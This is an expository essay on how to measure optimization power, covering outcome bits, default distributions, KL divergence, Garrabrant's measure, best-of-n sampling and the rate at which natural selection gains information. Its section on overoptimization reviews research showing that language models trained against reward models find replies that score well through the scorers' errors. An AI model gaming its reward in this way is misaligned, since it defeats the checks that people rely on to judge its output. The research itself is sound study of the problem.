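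The commenter anticipated this kind of repair. A default suited to the situation would also explain why getting a taco takes more optimization in a desert than in Berkeley, California. But constructing that default requires already knowing how hard tacos are to get in each place, which is close to what the measure was supposed to determine. The commenter concluded that working out the default is "the entire problem". The set-up suggests an obvious default for buttons and locks but not for the history of life, where the objection is hard to answer.

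### Leaving the optimizer out

If the default is a world without the optimizer, we have to remove the optimizer from the description and keep everything else. *Meaning and Agency* (Demski, 2023) uses one of Yudkowsky's examples to argue that this is harder than it looks. In the example, a friend is driving Yudkowsky to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict the turns, but he can predict that they will reach the airport.

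Suppose the route has ten junctions with three exits each, and only one sequence of turns leads to the airport. A driver who turned at random would get there once in 59,049 trips, so the friend scores 15.8 bits. But if Yudkowsky is 99% sure that the friend will arrive, the score calculated from that belief is only 0.01 bits. To get the higher score, Yudkowsky has to forget the friend's goal but remember the car, the roads and the junctions. Demski suspects that any general procedure for doing this would need an "agency detector" to decide what to forget. We could then use the measure to check agents we have already located, but not to find them.

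Altair answered in the comments that people perform this mental deletion easily. To judge how competent a friend is, Altair imagines a typical person in the same situation and compares the results. Altair also thinks that optimization is only meaningful relative to some expectation, so the need for a baseline isn't a defect. Demski agreed that people can do this, but doubted that there is a satisfying mathematical version of it that doesn't already depend on a way of detecting agents.

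Altair had answered a related objection in the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. A reader worried that someone who fully understood an optimizer would find its results unsurprising, so nothing would count as an optimizer to a person who knew everything. Altair replied that Yudkowsky's measure is meant to be relative to a prior. It measures how surprising the outcome would be if one assumed there was no optimizer, whatever one actually believes.

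In the same discussion, someone gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the owner thinks the room would have had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, the robot scores 11 bits for tidying it. Studying the robot's program doesn't change this score, but learning more about the room can. If the chance turns out to be 1 in 4,096, the robot scores 12 bits. An experiment could replace the imagined world without the robot, by preparing the same messy room with and without it. But estimating a chance as small as 1 in 2,048 would take many thousands of trials, and the experiment is impossible for natural selection because nobody can rerun the history of the Earth without it.

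Demski proposed a test of agency that uses an observer's honest beliefs, so it requires no deletion. The observer, Alice, regards Bob as an agent with a particular goal if she would copy whatever he chose were she pursuing that goal herself. The test gives a yes or no answer instead of a number. To compare two agents, Demski asks whose choice Alice would still copy after learning the other's.

This test avoids an artificial default, but it doesn't place everyone on a single scale. Demski expected the comparisons to produce a consistent order, but a commenter gave a counterexample. Suppose Alice has to guess the result of a hidden coin toss. Yusuf is wrong about the result a quarter of the time, and Zoe is wrong once in a hundred. Xavier raises a hand exactly when Zoe is wrong. Alice would follow Zoe over Yusuf, and Yusuf over Xavier, because Xavier's hand alone tells her nothing about the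 coin. But if she had only Zoe and Xavier, she would go against Zoe whenever Xavier raised a hand.

### Credit for a Moon landing

Natural selection produced humans, and humans landed on the Moon. Whether natural selection, humans or both get credit for the bits depends on what the default removes. Suppose the outcome is a working spacecraft from Earth landing on the Moon by 1969 with its passengers alive. Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the figures below are invented.

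| Default | Chance of the landing | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Earth without life | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 100 |
| Life but no humans | 2⁻⁹⁰ | 90 |
| Humans but no Apollo programme | 1/4 | 2 |
| Apollo programme without one of the astronauts | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Removing life also removes humans, so life and the selection that shaped it score 100 bits. Removing only humans gives them 90 bits, since some other species might conceivably have built a spacecraft. Each figure correctly measures how unlikely the landing would have been without life or without humans, but the two can't be added as shares of a total. Their sum is 190 bits, while the landing scores only 100 against a lifeless Earth, because most of the bits are counted twice. The astronaut who stood on the Moon scores almost no bits, since a trained replacement would probably have gone instead.

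One way to make the credits add up is to follow the probability through time and credit each contributor with the increase it caused. Suppose the probability had risen from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ on a lifeless Earth to 2⁻¹⁰ by the time humans appeared. Natural selection would then get 90 bits and humans the remaining 10. These credits add up to 100, but humans now get 10 bits instead of 90 for the same history. The split also depends on the date chosen for the appearance of humans. If that date is moved a million years earlier, humans also get the credit for whatever brain growth happened in that time.

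These figures also rank outcomes by a human goal. Going to the Moon did not give the astronauts larger families, so a ranking by fitness would place the landing no higher than many other ways the century could have gone. Its score would be close to zero. Natural selection made the landing possible, but this doesn't mean it optimized for the landing.

Yudkowsky discussed a smaller nested case in replying to Legg. IBM's programmers built Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Suppose a player who moved at random would beat a certain opponent once in 1,024 games. Each win then counts as 10 bits, and ten independent wins count as 100. Kasparov would have to make an effort in every game, but the programmers did their work once and could then get more wins by pressing a button. If they were credited with those wins, their score would rise every time somebody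 else started the machine.

Yudkowsky's solution was to compare Kasparov with Deep Blue, since both play chess, and the programmers with natural selection, since both produced a chess player. The programmers' side might also have to include the economy that built the hardware. These comparisons avoid double counting because they never add scores from different levels. They don't settle whether someone who creates a friendly AI is as powerful an optimizer as the AI, which another reader of *Optimization* had asked.

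If the default is what would have happened without the maker, the maker almost always scores at least as high as the AI it made, because the AI would not have existed without it and so the maker gets credit for whatever the AI achieves. By the same reasoning, natural selection could hardly ever score lower than the brains it produced. It is puzzling that a weak process can produce a strong agent only if we exclude the agent's achievements from the maker's score, for instance by comparing the wings that natural selection produced with the wings that engineers designed.

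### Six requirements for a measure

Outcome bits ignore how much better one outcome is than another, so a natural alternative is a measure that uses utilities. Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who wrote *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, published a result on such measures later in 2023. They hoped to derive optimization from utilities much as Claude Shannon had derived information from probabilities. Their set-up has a finite set of outcomes, a default distribution over them, the distribution an action produces, and a utility for each outcome. They listed six formal requirements for a score.

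| Requirement | Meaning | Do outcome bits meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Slight changes in probabilities or utilities change the score only slightly | No |
| Invariance under positive scaling | Multiplying every utility by the same positive number changes nothing | Yes |
| Invariance under translation | Adding the same number to every utility changes nothing | Yes |
| Zero for unchanged expected utility | An action that leaves expected utility at its default level scores zero | No |
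| Strict monotonicity | If one action gives higher expected utility than another, it scores higher | No |
| Convex-linearity | A random mixture of two actions scores the weighted average of their scores | Yes |

The two invariance requirements are needed because utilities have no natural zero or unit. An agent's choices among gambles show only how large one difference in utility is compared with another. Convex-linearity allows each outcome to have its own score, so that an action's score is the average over its possible outcomes. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel also informally required the measure to be interesting and not weird, and in particular to provide information that expected utility doesn't.

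Their counterexample to strict monotonicity for outcome bits has three outcomes, equally likely under the default, with utilities of 0, 3 and 4. The default gives a utility of at least 3 with probability two thirds, so getting 3 for certain scores 0.58 bits. A 4 scores 1.58 bits and a 0 scores none, so an even gamble between them averages 0.79 bits. The gamble therefore scores higher than the guaranteed 3, although its expected utility is only 2.

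| Action | Expected utility | Average bits |
|---|---|---|
| A certain 3 | 3.00 | 0.58 |
| Doing nothing (the default) | 2.33 | 0.72 |
| An even gamble on 0 or 4 | 2.00 | 0.79 |

Including the default makes the example worse for outcome bits, because ranking by bits exactly reverses the ranking by expected utility. Doing nothing scores 0.72 bits because the default sometimes produces a good outcome by luck, and the formula adds bits for good luck without subtracting any for bad luck. Continuity also fails in this example. If the utility of the worst outcome rises gradually from 0, a guaranteed utility of 3 scores 0.58 bits until the worst outcome also reaches 3. The score then drops to zero, because the default can no longer do worse than 3.

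MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel proved that a score meets all six requirements only if it is expected utility with a new zero and a new unit. Leaving aside the case where every outcome has the same utility, it must take this form:

score = (expected utility with the action − expected utility under the default) ÷ unit

The unit must be positive, and it may depend on the default and the utilities but not on the action. One possible unit is the gap between the best and worst utilities, which is 4 in the example. With this unit, a guaranteed utility of 3 scores 0.17, doing nothing scores 0, and the gamble scores −0.08.

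The proof starts from convex-linearity, which makes an action's score the average over its outcomes of some function *f*, where *f* gives the score of getting each outcome for certain. The invariance requirements mean that shifting or rescaling the utilities leaves *f* unchanged. By strict monotonicity, ranking gambles by their average *f* gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility. By a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, two utility functions that rank all gambles identically can differ only in their zero and their unit, so *f* is the original utility function, shifted and rescaled. An action that leaves expected utility unchanged must score zero, so the default's average *f* must be zero, which fixes the shift. Only the unit is left to choose, and continuity requires it to vary smoothly. Conversely, it is easy to show that any score built this way meets the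 six requirements.

The theorem doesn't rule out a useful measure, since a clever choice of unit might still reveal something new. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel considered their result moderately strong evidence against that possibility. The obvious choices of unit are fragile. If the unit is the gap in utility between the best and worst outcomes, adding an outcome with a utility of −996 and no chance of occurring cuts the score of a guaranteed utility of 3 from 0.17 to 0.0007.

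Any measure that is more than rescaled expected utility therefore has to give up at least one requirement, and giving up any of them has a drawback. Scott Garrabrant proposed giving up convex-linearity and measuring how far the default would have to shift to do as well. His measure meets the other five requirements, but an action's score is no longer the average of its outcomes' scores.

If we give up translation invariance, we can use a formula that Altair tentatively suggested in 2012, in a slightly different setting. It divides the change in expected utility by the size of the default's expected utility. A guaranteed utility of 3 then scores 0.29. If we add 100 to every utility, which leaves every preference unchanged, the score drops to 0.007.

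A measure that gives up scale invariance can have a fixed unit. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* examines an approach by Wentworth that turns utilities into probabilities and appears to give an answer in bits. However, the difference in bits between two actions equals the difference in their expected utilities. Doubling all the utilities doubles the bits, so the bits can't be used to compare how strongly two agents optimize if their utilities have different units.

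Outcome bits do not satisfy continuity, zero for unchanged expected utility, or strict monotonicity. These requirements concern utilities, so anyone who thinks, like Altair, that optimization needs only an ordering has little reason to insist on the last two. Outcome bits therefore suit natural selection, where a ranking is easier to defend than a set of utilities. The failures matter much more for an agent that chooses among gambles. An agent that tried to maximize its average bits would take the gamble on 0 or 4, even though doing nothing would be better by its own utilities.

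## Measuring power by distance from a default distribution

Nobody can calculate outcome bits without first ranking the outcomes. Another approach leaves the ranking out and measures how far the optimizer moved the probabilities of outcomes from the default distribution. The usual measure of this distance is KL divergence, which came up earlier as the gap between a trader's beliefs and the truth. If P is the distribution with the optimizer at work and Q is the default:

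KL divergence = sum over all outcomes of P × log(P ÷ Q)

Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits. Natural logarithms give it in nats, and a nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a parcel arrives on time half the time by default, and a dispatcher raises this to 90%. The divergence is 0.9 × log₂(1.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.2), or about 0.53 bits. If the dispatcher made on-time arrival certain, the divergence would be 1 bit.

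This measure is useful for comparing selection processes with the agents they produce because the same formula works for both, and using it doesn't require deciding what a process was optimizing for. A biologist can apply it to the shares of different genes in a population before and after selection, and a programmer to the probabilities of a language model's replies before and after training.

The distance still depends heavily on the choice of default. If a video-game player chooses among 10,000 sequences of button presses and the default is to pick one at random, no strategy can be more than 13.3 bits from the default. If the default is to leave the controller untouched, every button press has a default probability of zero, and any strategy that uses one is infinitely far away.

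The larger problem is that KL divergence counts all change, useful or not. A saboteur who makes 90% of parcels late also scores 0.53 bits. A population gets the same score if a gene with no effect on survival drifts by chance from a share of 50% to 90%. Suppose a language model spells "colour" the British way half the time, independently at each occurrence, and training makes it always do so. Ten occurrences in a reply then add 10 bits, even if no reader cares.

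### Garrabrant's repair

Garrabrant's measure, which is not convex-linear, is the smallest divergence between the default distribution and any distribution whose expected utility is at least as high as the action's. It therefore gives no credit for change beyond what was needed to reach that expected utility. If the action lowered expected utility, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest shift from the action's distribution that would restore the default's expected utility.

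The earlier example had three equally likely outcomes with utilities of 0, 3 and 4. The table adds two more actions.

| Action | Expected utility | KL divergence from default (bits) | Garrabrant's score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A certain 4 | 4.00 | 1.58 | Infinite |
| A certain 3 | 3.00 | 1.58 | 0.14 |
| Doing nothing | 2.33 | 0 | 0 |
| An even gamble on 0 or 4 | 2.00 | 0.58 | −0.02 |
| A certain 0 | 0.00 | 1.58 | −1.26 |

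Plain divergence gives the best and worst actions the same score, while Garrabrant's score ranks all five actions by expected utility. A guaranteed 3 scores only 0.14 bits because a much smaller change, shifting the three probabilities from a third each to a sixth, a third and a half, also gives an average of 3.

The infinite score comes from the order of the two distributions, since KL divergence isn't symmetric. Garrabrant's formula puts the default first, and the divergence is then infinite whenever an outcome that is possible under the default has zero probability under the new distribution. Only a guaranteed 4 has an expected utility of 4, and it leaves the other two outcomes with zero probability. With the order reversed, a guaranteed 4 scores 1.58 bits and a guaranteed 3 scores 0.12. AI researchers generally use this reversed order.

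The measure meets five of the six requirements. It uses utilities only to order distributions, so changing their zero or unit has no effect. If expected utility stays the same, the default itself is good enough and the smallest divergence is zero. A higher target leaves fewer distributions to choose from, so the smallest divergence rises, and it does so continuously. The measure fails the sixth requirement, convex-linearity, because the even gamble between an action that scores infinity and one that scores −1.26 scores −0.02.

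The measure also ignores difficulty, which is appropriate for measuring useful change but not skill. If the goal is income, a dull job that pays more than a successful bank robbery scores higher, although the robbery is harder to pull off.

### Choosing the best of 1,024

Best-of-*n* sampling is a simple selection process. A language model writes *n* replies to the same question, a scoring program rates them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. Suppose *n* is 1,024 and the scores are continuous, so no two replies tie.

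Let *u* be the fraction of default replies that a given reply beats. For a single default reply, *u* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of *n*, its probability density is *n* × *u*ⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

KL divergence = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

For 1,024 replies, the KL divergence is about 5.9 nats, or 8.6 bits. The chance that a default reply does at least as well is 1 − *u*, and the average of its negative logarithm is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* nats, which comes to 7.5 nats, or 10.8 outcome bits. Part of the difference arises because a single default reply averages 1.4 outcome bits by luck, while its KL divergence is zero. Subtracting those 1.4 bits leaves 9.4 outcome bits, which is still more than the 8.6 bits of KL divergence.

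The disagreement matters little for best-of-*n* alone, because the gap between the two measures stays close to 2.3 bits once *n* is large. It matters more when comparing methods. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) analyses an alternative called rewind-and-repeat, which keeps drawing replies until one reaches a fixed score. If a fraction *w* of default replies reach that score, the method needs 1/*w* draws on average and its KL divergence is log(1/*w*). The table applies the paper's formulas.

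| Method | Average draws | KL divergence (bits) | Average outcome bits | How often a default reply beats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,024 | 1,024 | 8.6 | 10.8 | 1 in 1,025 |
| Repeat until in the top 1/377 | 377 | 8.6 | 10.0 | 1 in 754 |
| Repeat until in the top 1/1,024 | 1,024 | 10.0 | 11.4 | 1 in 2,048 |

At equal KL divergence, best-of-*n* loses to default replies less often than rewind-and-repeat but needs almost three times as many draws. With equal draws, rewind-and-repeat does better. Which is the stronger optimizer therefore depends on whether we hold KL divergence or the number of draws fixed.

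Beirami and colleagues also proved that the usual KL formula for best-of-*n*, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Suppose a model can give two answers, each with a probability of one half. The best of 1,024 samples is almost certain to be the preferred answer, so the true divergence is almost exactly 1 bit, but the formula gives 8.6. The formula is accurate when the model has so many possible replies that it rarely produces the same one twice. For a question like "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already well above the true value at about 20 samples.

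Where the formula does hold, best-of-*n* uses little more than the minimum divergence needed for the reward it gets. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that, under strong assumptions about how the model generates text, best-of-*n* approaches the distribution that gets the most reward for a given divergence. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the comparison to models in which each symbol depends on earlier ones. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), a variant that draws a random number of replies comes even closer, within 0.007 nats of the minimum. This minimum is Garrabrant's measure with the order of the distributions reversed, so for these methods plain divergence and the repaired version nearly agree.

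### The overoptimization experiments

Reinforcement learning can also raise a language model's scores, by adjusting its weights instead of choosing among its replies. In both cases the score usually comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two replies a person would prefer. Some of the reward model's predictions are wrong, and a strong enough optimizer will find replies that score well because of these errors. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality overoptimization.

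Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this with GPT-3 models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy, using either best-of-*n* or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score as the model moved away from its starting point.

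The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With *d* for the square root of the KL divergence in nats, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-*n*: gold score = *d* × (α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: gold score = *d* × (α − β ln *d*)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The team chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

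Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold score and to start damaging it. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare amounts of optimization between methods, because a model can change in ways that affect neither the gold score nor the proxy score, and a tiny, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially.

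The methods looked much more alike at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score. KL divergence worked well for comparisons within a single method. For example, two language models of different sizes reached their best gold scores at almost the same divergence.

### What later experiments changed

Direct alignment algorithms train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three of them on models that summarized Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Quality again rose and then fell as divergence increased. The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning and a quadratic in *d*, the shape of the best-of-*n* formula, both fitted the results, so the data can't show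 which curve these algorithms follow.

Model size mattered more than in 2022. Under the same settings, a model with 1 billion parameters moved much further from its starting point than one with 6.9 billion, and began to deteriorate almost immediately. One of the three algorithms, IPO, was also less prone to overoptimization than the other two. The same divergence could therefore correspond to different amounts of overoptimization, even within this family of methods.

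*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the rise and fall as consistent across reinforcement learning, direct alignment and best-of-*n*. But not every imperfect scorer causes it. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a scorer that adds the same constant to every true reward still ranks replies correctly, so choosing the highest score does no harm.

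The divergence also limits how much the average reward can rise. For rewards between zero and some maximum, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) give this limit in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* as the maximum times the square root of half the KL divergence in nats. The limit is informative only for small divergences. At the 5.9 nats of best-of-1,024, it is 1.7 times the maximum possible reward. The paper mainly studies an existing variant of best-of-*n* that chooses among the candidates at random, with a bias towards higher scores. It found that this variant reduces overoptimization, especially when the proxy is poor.

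A more useful limit comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They assume that true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that the optimizer learns about them from *M* relevant comparisons between replies. The largest possible gain is then roughly:

σ × √(2 × the smaller of KL divergence and ln *M*)

For best-of-1,024 with plenty of data, the limit is 3.4σ. This is close to what a perfect scorer would achieve, since the best of 1,024 draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.2σ above the mean. Once the divergence exceeds ln *M*, moving further from the default distribution can't raise the limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information to identify which direction is better.

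Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score grew about as fast as √(ln *M*), although ln *M* fitted nearly as well for the smallest proxy. The pattern held for both best-of-*n* and an idealized form of reinforcement learning that reweights existing replies without training a network. This is consistent with the 2022 result, and suggests that the gap between the methods arose because some of the divergence in actual training comes from changes unrelated to the score, which the idealized version doesn't make.

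### Ranking a selection process against an agent

Two selection methods can be equally far from the default distribution and get different results, even with the same starting model and the same scorer. Comparing natural selection with an engineer is harder still, because their distances usually refer to different things. The distance between two populations' genes is at least as large as the distance between the wings those genes produce, because many genetic changes don't affect the wing. Measuring natural selection by genes and the engineer by finished wings would therefore favour natural selection.

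Garrabrant's measure would avoid this if both worked on the same task with the same default and utilities. But by strict monotonicity, it would then rank them exactly as expected utility does. We would already know which did better, and the measure would only convert the difference into bits. This could help with comparisons across tasks, but the bits would then depend on how hard each default made its task, which was already a problem with outcome bits.

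Distance is also a poor guide to how much is at stake. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, where a scorer overrates the second. Moving most of the probability to the first output makes the error matter less, even though the divergence is 0.280 nats, while moving a little towards the second makes it matter more with a divergence of only 0.013 nats.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that an arbitrarily small divergence can produce an arbitrarily high average reward when rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extremely high values falls more slowly than exponentially. The two reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed, so this may be uncommon in current training. Their search for high-scoring strings of text showed that a large divergence can also add little reward. Using the best string 1% of the time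 would move a model about 13 nats but raise its average reward by less than 0.03.

The divergence can be small even when an agent greatly increases its expected winnings. Suppose a lottery ticket has a one in 10 million chance of winning a million pounds, and an agent finds a way to raise the chance to one in 10,000. Its expected winnings rise from 10 pence to 100 pounds, but the divergence is less than a thousandth of a bit, and Garrabrant's score is even smaller. The divergence is more than 600 times as large for the population whose useless gene drifted from 50% to 90%.

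## How fast selection and learning take in information

Outcome bits and KL divergence don't depend on how many steps a result took, so all three ways of opening the twenty-switch lock scored the same. The three methods differ in how much information they gain per step. Reading the code from a slip of paper gives 20 bits at once, and testing one switch for a click gives 1 bit. A blind guess gives about 0.00002 bits on average, because it nearly always fails and then rules out only one code in a million.

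Geneticists have tried since 1961 to estimate how fast natural selection takes in information, in bits per generation, and AI researchers now estimate the same rate for training, in bits per example. Their answers differ greatly, partly because they count information in different places. A population can hold information that no single genome contains, and much of the information in a genome or a neural network may never affect the organism's traits or the network's outputs.

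### One bit for killing half

Suppose half the animals in a population have blue eyes and half have brown, eye colour is inherited, and every brown-eyed animal dies before breeding. The whole next generation has blue eyes. Selection has settled one choice between two equally common options, which is 1 bit of information. If a pair has 16 children and only two survive, selection can multiply a gene's share by at most eight, which is 3 bits. If half of each generation dies, a gene carried by one animal in 1,024 needs at least ten generations to take over, even if every carrier survives to breed.

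The geneticist Motoo Kimura made an early version of this argument in his 1961 paper *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*. He in effect measured genetic information in outcome bits, with chance as the default. The rate at which this information accumulates is proportional to the fitness a population loses while a better gene replaces a worse one. Kimura's estimate of that loss corresponds to about 0.29 bits per generation, or roughly 100 million bits since the Cambrian period began 500 million years ago.

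*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates a similar limit, first published in 1995. The limit covers only information expressed in an organism's traits. A species gains 1 bit when it goes from a mixture of blue and brown eyes to all blue, or when the spread of its body weights halves from 10 kg to 5 kg. If each pair has *N* offspring, the long-term gain is at most about log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation, which is 1 bit for four offspring. All traits share this total, so the share for any one part of the body is typically a small fraction of a bit. Worden infers that the human brain contains very little design information that other mammals' brains lack. At 20 years a generation, 1 bit per generation for two million years would come to 12.5 kilobytes.

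### MacKay's much higher figure

The physicist David MacKay reached a very different result in 1999. In his model, a genome has *G* positions, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation and the fitter half survives. If mutation is the only source of variety, the population gains roughly 1 bit per generation. If parents also mix their genes (recombination), it can gain on the order of √*G* bits per generation.

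Suppose a genome has 10,000 positions, each set at random to good or bad. The average genome has 5,000 good positions, with a standard deviation of 50, and the fitter half of the population averages about 5,040. Mating then reshuffles the survivors' genes and restores most of the spread, so the next round of deaths can raise the average by nearly as much again. One death can have a large effect because the least fit animals tend to carry many bad genes, which are all removed together.

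Adding these 40 good positions raises the share of good positions from 50% to 50.4%, which moves the distribution of genomes by a KL divergence of only 0.46 bits, not 40. But the divergence grows with the square of the increase in that share. If mating reshuffles the genes completely, ten generations raise the share to about 54% and the divergence to about 46 bits, even though killing half the population ten times should have supplied only 10 bits.

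Worden replies that MacKay never properly defined the information being counted, and that the assumption of additive fitness is "absurd". How a protein folds depends on its whole sequence. Every enzyme in a cycle of chemical reactions has to work, so the genes' contributions multiply, and if one is zero, the product is zero. A complex organ also fails if one of its parts is wrong.

Multiplication alone does not justify the lower limit. In MacKay's model, the top-ranked half of the genomes survive, and a product of positive numbers ranks genomes in the same order as the sum of their logarithms. Worden's objection is much stronger for parts that are useless until several others are in place, as in a new sense organ, than for traits like height, which depend on many genes with small effects.

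### Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes

In *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky took the limit of about 1 bit per generation from this literature and tried to calculate how much working DNA a mammal could have. Copying errors change roughly one DNA base in 100 million per generation. A harmful mutation persists until a death removes it, and a mildly harmful one spreads further first, so each mutation leads to one death on average. Yudkowsky concluded that 1 bit of selection per generation could protect at most 100 million bases, or 25 megabytes.

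Yudkowsky then tested the argument with a simulation and got a different answer. Each pair of parents had four children, and the fitter half of the population survived. A faster version by the programmer Wei Dai indicated that the sustainable amount of information scales with the inverse square of the mutation rate. At a mutation rate of one in 100 million, that would be on the order of 10¹⁶ bases, while the human genome has about three billion.

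In *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)*, Yudkowsky accepts that the calculation failed. It failed for the same reason that MacKay's population learned so fast, which is that one death can remove many mutations, even if each mutation may take one death to remove. If genomes carry *M* harmful mutations on average, removing the worse half of the population lowers the average by about √*M*. Yudkowsky also says that Worden's limit must be wrong or depend on further assumptions. He still considers some speed limit likely, and the calculation's failure doesn't show that the human genome contains more than 25 megabytes of information. The inverse-square result requires random mating and perfect removal of the least fit.

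The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had raised a separate problem in the comments. If a program grows mostly by random changes and its programmer may correct only *K* bits, far more than *K* bits could end up being useful, because the corrections interact with the random parts. Yudkowsky agreed that the amount of working DNA can exceed the information that selection supplied, for instance when a gene is duplicated and the copy changes slightly to do a new job. But every working base would still need protection from copying errors.

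Watkins's *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel* (2008) uses a thought experiment to define how much information selection can put into a genome. Alice is in prison and can send Bob a message only by breeding fruit flies. She chooses which flies mate for many generations, then releases them. Bob catches one, reads its DNA and tries to work out the message. The amount of information Alice can send this way is the amount that selection can write into a genome.

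Bob may catch only one fly because, if he could catch more, Alice could encode the message in the proportions of different flies. She could do that in a single generation, and no fly would carry more than a tiny part of the message. Information held by the population in this way could not explain how one egg contains the instructions for a fly. Under Watkins's definition, the capacity with sexual reproduction again grows as the inverse square of the mutation rate. Without sex, it grows only as the inverse of the mutation rate times the logarithm of the population size.

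### Information as divergence from neutral evolution

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, put these results into one framework. Their default is neutral evolution, in which fitness makes no difference to who reproduces. The information is the KL divergence between the results with selection and the results without it, measured at three levels:

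| Level | What the distributions describe |
|---|---|
| Population | The frequencies of all the genotypes |
| Genotype | One genome drawn at random |
| Phenotype | The traits of one organism |

The population figure is always at least as large as the genotype figure, which is at least as large as the phenotype figure. Selection can change how varied a population is without changing the average frequency of any gene, and that change counts only at the population level. Selection may also favour some genomes over others that produce the same trait, which counts at the genotype level but not at the phenotype level.

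Hledík and colleagues then prove a limit on the speed at which the population gains information:

gain per generation ≤ *k* × *N* × average cost of selection

Here *N* is the population size, and *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection affects the choice of both parents. The cost measures how far selection changes the choice of a single parent. If half the animals never breed and the rest breed equally, the cost is 1 bit, the same figure as in the original argument. But a sexual population of 1,000 involves 2,000 choices of parent each generation, so it can gain up to 2,000 bits per generation.

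How close a population can get to the limit depends on the strength of selection. Suppose a useful mutation appears in one member of an asexual population of 100. By chance alone, its descendants would have a 1% probability of eventually taking over the population. If only carriers can reproduce, the mutation takes over in one generation. Raising the probability from 1% to 100% gains 6.6 bits, and the cost of selection is also 6.6 bits, so selection gains 1 bit per unit of cost. Much of that cost comes from making the takeover fast, and the speed leaves no trace in the final population.

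Weak selection raises the chance of a takeover without dictating how it happens. If it raises the probability from 1% to 2%, the gain is only 0.006 bits, but the limit allows a cost a hundred times smaller. In general, selection can gain up to *N* bits per unit of cost when very weak, and as little as 1 bit when very strong.

A gain of 0.006 bits matters only if many such gains can accumulate together. Hledík and colleagues tested this with a simulated population of 40 organisms and 1,000 genes, each with a good and a bad version. Every good version raised fitness by 1%. Each organism started with about 500 good versions, and the population mated, recombined and mutated until the distribution settled.

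Each gene was close to random, holding about 0.088 bits, which corresponds to having the good version roughly two times in three. But the total number of good versions, the trait under selection, held 88.0 bits, which is about as surprising as getting heads in two thirds of 1,000 fair coin tosses. Maintaining this information took 0.0012 bits per generation, or 1 bit for every 71,000 bits maintained.

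This largely explains the earlier disagreement. Kimura's and Worden's calculations ignore chance, so they give the limit that applies when selection is strong. In MacKay's model, each gene only slightly affects whether its carrier reaches the top half, so selection on it is weak. Worden's objection to additive fitness does not apply to the simulation, where each good version of a gene multiplies fitness by 1.01. The proof of the limit doesn't require additive fitness.

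Hledík and colleagues' formula implies that humans could fill 10% of the genome with information in about a million generations at a small cost of selection. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and some of it reversed earlier changes. Interactions between genes can also reduce the gain, so Worden's point about complex organs may still hold. The definition of the information gained is still unsettled, and *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) proposes a different quantity, "reproductive information", based on describing an organism in a code built from its fitness landscape.

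### What a reward tells a network

A pass-or-fail reward in reinforcement learning resembles survival, because it gives one yes-or-no result for a long series of actions. If a model passes with probability *p*, a single reward carries at most the entropy of the pass rate:

bits per reward = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) applies this to groups of eight attempts at the same task. Each attempt carries 1 bit when four pass and 0.54 bits when only one passes. A supervised example supplies the correct answer instead. If the model gave that answer probability *p*, seeing it provides −log₂ *p* bits.

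| Chance of the correct answer | Bits from a pass-or-fail reward | Bits from seeing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 | 9.97 |
| 1 in 8 | 0.54 | 3.00 |
| 1 in 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 in 10 | 0.47 | 0.15 |

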